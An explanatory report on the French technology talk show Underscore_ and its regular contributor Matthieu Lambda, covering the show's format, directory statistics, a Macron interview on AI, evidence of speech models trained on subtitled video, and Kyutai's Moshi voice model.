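# Matthieu Lambda and the French technology show Underscore_

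## Matthieu Lambda's career and how Underscore_ is made

Matthieu Lambda is a French YouTuber and streamer who appears regularly on Underscore_, a French technology talk show (the underscore is part of the name). Michaël de Marliave, a YouTuber who works under the name Micode, presents the show and publishes it as video and as a podcast. He usually discusses a hack, a piece of software, a company or a scientific idea with one regular contributor and one guest.

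The show's subjects vary widely. In April 2026, the newest *Underscore_* episodes listed in the podcast database Rephonic included an interview with Jean-Baptiste Kempf, who leads development of the VLC media player, about security flaws in VLC. Another episode covered unidentified drones over the base at Brest, and a third explained how an engineer at the network-equipment maker Ubiquiti stole data from the company.

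My Podcast Data's *Underscore_* page, from March 2025, has an older tagline that describes the programme as a talk show presented by Micode for IT enthusiasts, on entrepreneurship, hacking, development and AI. A year later, the tagline offered conversations with people who build things and listed AI first, followed by hacking and robotics. It no longer mentioned Micode.

### Lambda's place in the team

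The firmest dates in Lambda's career come from 2026 episodes of Underscore_. In February he was on set for *Les méthodes inavouables des géants de l'IA*, a 30-minute interview with the entrepreneur Jean-Louis Quéguiner. On 23 March the show republished a 22-minute conversation with a hacker who uses the name gad_hack, also with Lambda on set. That episode is labelled "rediff", French shorthand for a rerun, so it was recorded earlier. On 9 November he and de Marliave interviewed Neil Zeghidour, a specialist in AI voice systems.

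These credits don't include the year Lambda joined or any information about his own channels, his earlier work or how he came to know de Marliave. Any account of these based on a line in an episode description would be guesswork.

Sources differ on Lambda's title. Pod Engine, a podcast directory that has no connection with *Underscore_*, lists three hosts for the show: de Marliave, Lambda and Tiffany Souterre. The show's own description of the March rerun, on Apple Podcasts' *Technologies* page, credits de Marliave as "animateur" and Lambda as "chroniqueur". In French broadcasting, the animateur leads the programme, while a chroniqueur is a regular contributor who introduces topics and questions the guests.

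Pod Engine also lists Souterre as a "host", while the show credits her as "chroniqueuse", the feminine of Lambda's credit, "chroniqueur", in a segment dated November 2022. The directory therefore seems to use "host" for any regular member of the presenting team, which would explain Lambda's two credits. Pod Engine is also the less careful source, since its summary of an episode from 16 November 2026 still has the placeholder "[Host Name]" where a person's name should be. The show's credit is the better guide to what Lambda does, but Pod Engine's list is decent evidence that he is a regular.

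Neither credit shows that Lambda co-founded Underscore_. If one person founded it, the evidence points to de Marliave, known as Micode. Every directory lists him as the publisher, the old tagline named him as presenter, and the show's merchandise is sold in a shop collection under his name. This evidence is circumstantial, because a show's publisher isn't necessarily its founder, and someone else may have helped start it. The credits do indicate a team with one lead presenter and at least two regular contributors, including Lambda.

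### From the live broadcast to the segment

Underscore_ airs live, and much of what people later watch or hear is a segment, a single subject or interview published on its own.

The segment from November 2022 is a fair example of what happens on set. The guest was David Louapre, who makes the science channel ScienceEtonnante. He, de Marliave and Souterre tried out a web simulator live, in which very simple creatures compete and reproduce so that natural selection plays out in a few minutes. They discussed cases where the creatures behaved counterintuitively and how much people can learn about real adaptation from such a simple model.

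The gad_hack interview is closer to a detective story. Attackers had broken into a server that hosted about a hundred websites. Instead of just cleaning the machine, the guest followed their trail and ended up inside an organised group of Chinese hackers. The interview goes through his method step by step, so a chroniqueur's questions matter. A credit alone doesn't show how much of the preparation Lambda did.

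Each published segment then gets its own title and a description with a fixed layout: a short summary, then links to the material discussed, the names and roles of the people on set, and some commercial links. The show can rerun old segments, as it did with the gad_hack one.

How much of a broadcast ends up in the podcast has varied a lot. PodcastAI, another directory, has five episodes from February 2025 with their lengths:

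| Date | Subject | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | How smartphones create their illusions | 47 minutes |
| 20 February | A coming problem for banks | 142 minutes |
| 23 February | Why no-code tools are a trap for start-ups | 82 minutes |
| 25 February | Code from 1960 that the world economy still depends on | 59 minutes |
| 28 February | Special: interview with Emmanuel Macron | 45 minutes |

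The banking episode lasts nearly two and a half hours and is the only one of the five with a season and episode number (season 5, episode 9). Both details are consistent with a recording of a whole broadcast, although the title names only one subject. The segment with Louapre lasts 14 minutes and the one with gad_hack lasts 22. The other episodes in the table are longer than these two segments but shorter than the banking episode, so the podcast did not simply switch from one fixed length to another.

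Some listeners disliked the change. In reviews that Rephonic had collected by April 2026, one listener asked for the full recordings of the live shows to come back, saying they had contained more information. Another asked where the recordings had gone and complained that the podcast had become the soundtrack of the YouTube videos. These are only two reviews, and other listeners on the same page were happy, with an average rating of 4.9 out of 5. But the complaints show that the podcast once carried whole broadcasts, and that by then at least some of its regular listeners could no longer find them there.

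### How many people it reaches

The largest figure available is Underscore_'s YouTube total of 122,522,034 views as of 3 July 2025, according to Pod Engine. It does not show how many different people watched or how well a typical video does.

The podcast's rank varies widely between charts. In Rephonic's April 2026 listing, it was first in Apple's French technology podcast chart and 77th in Apple's French chart for all podcasts. First place in technology is an achievement, but the gap between the two ranks shows how small that category is next to news, comedy or true crime. The podcast was also eighth among popular podcasts in France on YouTube and 155th in Spotify's French trending chart. It had a small following abroad, ranking 69th in Apple's technology chart for Canada. Charts change daily, and these ranks come from a single reading.

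Ratings are an even looser measure. Rephonic counted about 6,200 in April 2026 and Pod Engine counted 4,091 in October, but the difference comes from the platforms they cover, not from a fall in ratings. Rephonic combines several platforms, while Pod Engine counts only Spotify and Apple's American store, where the French-language show had 18 ratings.

De Marliave also has a second podcast, which is easy to confuse with Underscore_. In October 2025, Rephonic's *Micode* listing showed 18 episodes and a tagline that places the podcast alongside the talk show. It was then 15th in Apple's French technology chart. Its numbers should not be added to those of Underscore_.

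### How many episodes there are

This ought to be the easiest fact to establish about a podcast, and the directories do not agree on it.

| Directory | Date | Episodes | Stated frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| My Podcast Data | March 2025 | 280 | "5 days" (no label) |
| Rephonic | April 2026 | 294 | Twice weekly |
| Pod Engine | November 2026 | 548 | Weekly |

The "5 days" is probably the average gap between episodes, since 280 episodes over the four years from February 2021 is one every five days or slightly more. The unlabelled "01:05:43" next to it is therefore probably the average length. If so, the typical episode in early 2025 ran for over an hour, three times as long as the gad_hack segment.

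Recent release dates favour Rephonic's account of how often episodes come out. The three newest episodes in Pod Engine's list came out on Monday 9, Thursday 12 and Monday 16 November 2026, a rate of two a week, despite Pod Engine's own frequency label. One Belgian listener also took two a week to be the normal rate on YouTube, and asked why the podcast did not keep to it.

New releases alone cannot explain the episode totals. The podcast grew by only 14 episodes in the roughly thirteen months between the first two counts, far too few for a weekly show. It then grew by 254 in the roughly seven months between the second and third counts, when two episodes a week would have added around 60. Most likely, the team reworked the back catalogue, taking down long recordings at some stage and adding older segments one by one under their original dates.

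The description of the Louapre segment slightly supports this. It is dated November 2022 but links to Mammouth IA, an AI product whose makers present it as an answer to the state of the market in April 2024. Somebody must have written or edited the description long after November 2022. This doesn't prove that the team uploaded hundreds of old segments, and one of the directories may have miscounted. In any case, none of the three totals reliably shows how many times Underscore_ has gone on air, because one evening's broadcast can become several episodes.

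### How the show pays for itself

Underscore_ has at least two visible ways of earning money. The podcast's tagline in April 2026 came with an email address for partnerships, so the show is open to commercial deals. The episode descriptions also link to a shop with Micode and Underscore_ merchandise. These listings do not show how much either brings in or what share of the costs it covers.

Just above the merchandise link is one to Mammouth IA ("IA" is the French abbreviation for AI), which sells a single subscription to many companies' AI models, so customers don't have to pay for each separately. Mammouth AI's *Démocratiser l'accès aux meilleurs modèles d'IA*, a presentation aimed largely at small and medium-sized businesses, lists a starting price of €10 a month per user, rising to €20 for heavier use. The subscription includes more than 15 text and image models, all available through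 one interface. The company promises to host data in Europe and not to train models on it. Its chief executive is Luc Bouvattier, and Mammouth AI's *Terms of Service* (2025) names Mammouth AI SAS as the legal entity behind the product.

It is unclear whether this is sponsorship. The link looks like advertising, and a paid partnership would be the usual explanation. But the wording only invites people to discover the product, without calling Mammouth a sponsor or partner, and the company's presentation does not mention Underscore_ or Micode. The link could also be explained by a commission on subscriptions, a stake in the company, or a favour to a friend.

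The link appears under the interview with Quéguiner, which is about AI companies, and also under the ones about Chinese hackers and simulated evolution. All three descriptions have the same notice about ordering merchandise before 15 January, even though one is for a rerun that came out in late March. This looks like a standard footer pasted across the catalogue, and its presence under an AI episode is not evidence that Mammouth had any say in that episode. Still, the show regularly covers the AI industry while sending its audience to a company that sells access to AI models, and a viewer would reasonably want to know on what terms.

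## Artificial intelligence on Underscore_ and Lambda's part in it

Underscore_ moved AI to the front of its tagline, but My Podcast Data still had the old tagline more than two years after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. If ChatGPT changed the show, the show was slow to reflect that in its tagline.

A count of AI titles for each year would be better evidence, but it would require a complete, dated list of episodes, and the directories' public pages each show only a few recent ones. Three of these short lists, from PodcastAI (February 2025), Rephonic (April 2026) and Pod Engine (November 2026), contain twelve episodes in total. Four have a visible title or summary that mentions AI: one of PodcastAI's five, one of Rephonic's four and two of Pod Engine's three. Twelve episodes are too few to establish a trend, and all date from 2025 or later, so they cannot show whether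 coverage grew after ChatGPT's release.

Lambda has no credit on any AI episode from 2021 to 2024 in these listings. The only segment from those years with full credits is the simulation of natural selection with Souterre, which Apple Podcasts dates to sixteen days before ChatGPT's release. Lambda's documented work on AI therefore starts in 2026, although he may have covered it earlier.

### The interview with President Macron, February 2025

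On 28 February 2025 the podcast released a special interview with Emmanuel Macron, *La France est-elle prête pour l'IA ?* ("Is France ready for AI?"). France had hosted an international AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February, with India as co-chair. PodcastAI lists the interview's title, date and length, but no interviewer. De Marliave is the natural guess, since he leads the show, and Lambda may well have been there, but without a credit there is no basis for attributing any of the questions to Lambda.

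The listing has no summary of Macron's answers either. He set out his position at length that month, first to the American broadcaster CNN and then at the summit. Those statements give an idea of the views he brought to the interview, but they do not show what he told Underscore_.

On the Thursday before the summit, Macron told CNN, "We are not in the race today," Ataman and Quest reported in *Europe ‘not in the AI race today,’ French President Macron says*. By Monday evening he was telling an audience of investors and founders that France was back in the race. The difference was largely the €109 billion of private investment in France that Macron (2025) announced in *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*. The money came from French and foreign investors, and much of it was for data centres. He said that, relative to the size of the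 French market, this matched the big recent announcements in the United States.

His main argument for building the data centres in France was that the country had electricity to spare. It had exported about 90 terawatt-hours the year before, and the government had identified 35 sites. He put the nuclear share of French electricity above 75%, though the 2024 figure was about two thirds. He also wanted France to train 100,000 data and AI specialists a year, up from 40,000.

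Macron told CNN he feared that Europe would only consume AI and have no control over its direction. At the summit he urged European companies to buy European, arguing that American, Chinese and Indian buyers already choose domestic products when good ones exist. He cited an agreement that Peugeot and Citroën had just finalised with Mistral, the French AI developer.

The investment plan only partly addresses that fear. Some of the €109 billion is foreign, and Macron wanted American and Asian partners to help manufacture chips. A data centre outside Paris gives French companies nearby computing power, and the building is subject to French law, but it can still belong to a foreign fund, use foreign chips and run a foreign company's models. It is unclear whether anyone on Underscore_ pressed Macron on this.

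His main complaint about regulation was that it is slow. He called for simpler European rules, in step with the rest of the world, and promised that data centre projects would follow the approach used to rebuild Notre-Dame cathedral, with a fixed deadline, streamlined procedures and one person in charge. In the same speech he promised to keep defending copyright. The two promises are hard to reconcile when a developer wants to train a model on other people's work, because asking every owner for permission is very slow.

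### Did AI companies train on YouTube without permission?

A year later, Underscore_ took up that problem in the interview with Jean-Louis Quéguiner, this time with Lambda on set. The interview's title means "The AI giants' shameful methods". Quéguiner founded Gladia, a French company that sells automatic transcription, so he knows how engineers build speech models and also competes with some of the companies discussed.

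The show's description on Apple Podcasts opens by asking whether the AI giants trained their models by taking huge amounts of material from YouTube and social networks without authorisation, a question the title already answers. The description credits Quéguiner with revealing the methods and the legal risks, and quotes the remark that crime sometimes pays without naming the speaker. It does not attribute any particular question or opinion to Lambda.

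It also names three technical clues: invented subtitles, background noise, and the alignment of sound with text. When a recording has a silent stretch, a speech-recognition model can insert a line that nobody said, such as "Subtitles by Jeanne, thanks for watching".

The explanation starts with the training data, since a speech-recognition model learns from short pieces of audio paired with their text. Hiring people to transcribe audio is expensive, and subtitled videos supply millions of such pairs. But subtitlers also sign their work, usually at the beginning or end of a video, over music or silence. When an engineer cuts the video into short clips, some of them pair a subtitler's credit with audio that contains no speech.

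During training, the model learns which text is likely for a given sound. Clear speech narrows the choice to a few words, but silence barely narrows it, so the model produces whatever text most often accompanied silence in its training data.

A transcription model should output no text for silent audio, but it sometimes does, perhaps because of a seemingly sensible step in cleaning the training data. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 silent clips, 900 with blank subtitles and 100 with a credit. A model trained on all of them would usually output nothing for silence. But if engineers remove every clip with blank subtitles because it contains nothing to transcribe, only the 100 silent clips with a credit remain, and the model learns to output a credit for silence.

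An invented credit is good evidence that the training data included subtitled video, because a model would rarely learn to thank people for watching from audiobooks or recorded phone calls.

It is much weaker evidence for the rest of the accusation. Films, television programmes and online lectures also have subtitle credits, so the line may not have come from YouTube. The company may not have downloaded anything itself, because it could have bought a dataset or trained its model on transcripts from an older model that already produced the same credit. The credit also doesn't show how much video the training set contained.

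Whether a company had permission to use the material is a separate question. Some creators publish under licences that allow reuse. European law also lets companies copy works for data mining if they have lawful access and the owner has not opted out, but a platform's terms of use may forbid downloading even where copyright law allows it. A line of text in a transcript cannot show whether the company had permission. Neither can the absence of invented credits, since the company may have cleaned its data better.

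The description only names the other two clues, but they could work as follows. A model that generates speech also copies the background sounds in its training recordings, so if its output contains faint music or street noise, those recordings probably weren't made in a studio. The alignment clue could come from subtitles, because subtitlers shorten sentences for readers and leave lines on screen after the speaker has finished. A model that condenses or mistimes speech in the same way may have learned this from subtitles. Both clues point to found recordings in general rather than to YouTube specifically.

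Text that exists in only one place, such as a misspelt name in the subtitles of a single YouTube video, would be better evidence. If a model reproduced the misspelling, coincidence would be hard to believe, although the company could still have got the text from somebody else's dataset. A court would want download records as proof of who copied what.

The description also mentions a trade-off between the quantity of data, its quality and the range of languages, which helps explain why a company would take the legal risk. Clean studio recordings with exact transcripts are scarce, especially outside English. Online video has noise and bad subtitles, but it is available in a great many languages.

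### Neil Zeghidour and Moshi, November 2026

The clearest record of Lambda questioning someone about AI is the 9 November 2026 interview with Neil Zeghidour, because Pod Engine names Lambda as an interviewer. The episode's title translates as "Tech giants rely on this Parisian AI".

Zeghidour runs Gradium, a company that builds speech models, and previously worked at Meta and Google DeepMind. According to AI Engineer's *Neil Zeghidour*, he was the first author of SoundStream, a system that compresses audio with a neural network, and later helped create the Paris research lab Kyutai. At Kyutai he worked on Moshi, a voice AI that listens and speaks at the same time.

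Pod Engine's machine-written summary of the interview covers Moshi and what it might do for voice assistants by 2026. That forecast is odd because the episode is dated November 2026. Either the software misreported the conversation or the recording was made well before its release, which would not be unusual for a show that reruns segments.

Kyutai launched Moshi in July 2024. The lab had opened the previous November with €300 million, and Fortune (2024) named the French billionaires Xavier Niel and Rodolphe Saadé and the former Google chairman Eric Schmidt among its funders. Niel called the lab's products "the best in class worldwide". According to Kyutai (2024), a team of eight built Moshi from scratch in six months. The lab put a demonstration online on the day of the launch, so the public could try Moshi before OpenAI released the similar feature it had been advertising, as Practical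 AI's *Full-duplex, real-time dialogue with Kyutai* also noted.

Most voice assistants use a chain of three models. One turns the user's speech into text, a second writes a reply and a third reads the reply aloud. On another programme, GetPodcast's *Voice AI's Big Moment*, Zeghidour called this the "cascaded" approach and discussed why it dominates.

The chain has three weaknesses in conversation. It is slow, because it has to detect that the user has finished before it can start answering, and each model adds a delay. It loses tone of voice at the first step, so a delighted "great" and a sarcastic "great" become the same text. It also depends on people taking turns. Speakers interrupt each other and say "mm-hm" while the other person is talking, and a chain tends to treat these sounds as mistakes or as the start of a new turn.

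Moshi does without turns. Its first component, a codec called Mimi, cuts sound into frames of 80 milliseconds, or 12.5 frames a second, and describes each frame with eight numbers. Each number is a choice among 2,048 possibilities, which takes 11 bits, so a second of speech comes to

12.5 × 8 × 11 = 1,100 bits.

The same second of uncompressed audio takes 384,000 bits (24,000 samples of 16 bits each). Mimi compresses it by a factor of about 350, making speech small enough for a language model to handle much as it handles words.

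The language model then processes two streams of these numbers, one for the user's voice and one for its own. Every 80 milliseconds it takes in the user's newest frame and produces its own next frame, which may be part of a word or silence. Moshi is "listening" when the frames it produces are silent, and it never has to detect the end of a turn. If the user interrupts mid-sentence, that speech is part of the input for the next frame, so the model can stop.

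Moshi still uses text when it speaks. Just before it produces the sound of a word, it predicts the word as text, a technique its developers call "Inner Monologue". This makes its speech more coherent, because the underlying model first learned language from writing. However, Moshi doesn't need a transcript of what the user says, so the user's tone can still affect the reply.

Moshi's minimum delay is 160 milliseconds. It needs 80 for a frame of audio to fill up and another 80 because it produces the finer details of the sound one frame late. In practice the delay is about 200 milliseconds, close to the usual gap between speakers in human conversation, while a chain of separate models can take several seconds.

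Besides quick replies, people want an assistant that reasons well, and here the chain has a large advantage because its middle link can be any text model, including the most capable one on the market. A developer can also read the text that passes through it. Moshi's ability to reason comes from the fairly small language model inside it. Kyutai evidently saw the appeal of the chain. In May 2025, less than a year after showing how to do without it, the lab released Unmute, which adds faster speech recognition and speech synthesis to any text model. Kyutai (2025) presented this as a way to give voice assistants the reasoning of large language models.

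The listing does not name the tech giants mentioned in the title. The title's claim about them is plausible, because Kyutai released Moshi's weights, codec and code, and other companies can build on them. But Zeghidour sells speech technology, so a list of the companies that use his work, and what they use it for, would be more convincing than the title alone.

A week later, on 16 November, the show covered the use of AI in archaeology with an episode on the papyrus scrolls of Herculaneum. The eruption of Vesuvius in 79 AD turned the scrolls to charcoal, and they crumble when anyone tries to unroll them. Researchers scan them with X-rays, flatten the layers on a computer and train a model to spot traces of ink. A prize competition worth over a million dollars drew outsiders into the work. The public listing does not name the presenter, so Lambda's role in the episode, if any, is unknown.

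### Lambda's own views on AI

The episode descriptions and directory listings contain no statement by Lambda on AI risk, jobs, regulation or alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend). He may have expressed views on air or on his own channels. However, his interview questions would not necessarily reflect his views, since part of an interviewer's job is to raise objections he may not share.

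The Zeghidour interview is a good place to look for his own words. Pod Engine has transcribed it along with 157 other episodes, and subscribers can search the full text. The show is in French, but the short "word for word" sample that Pod Engine publishes from the Herculaneum episode is mostly in English, with two French words left in, so subscribers should check anything they find against the recording.
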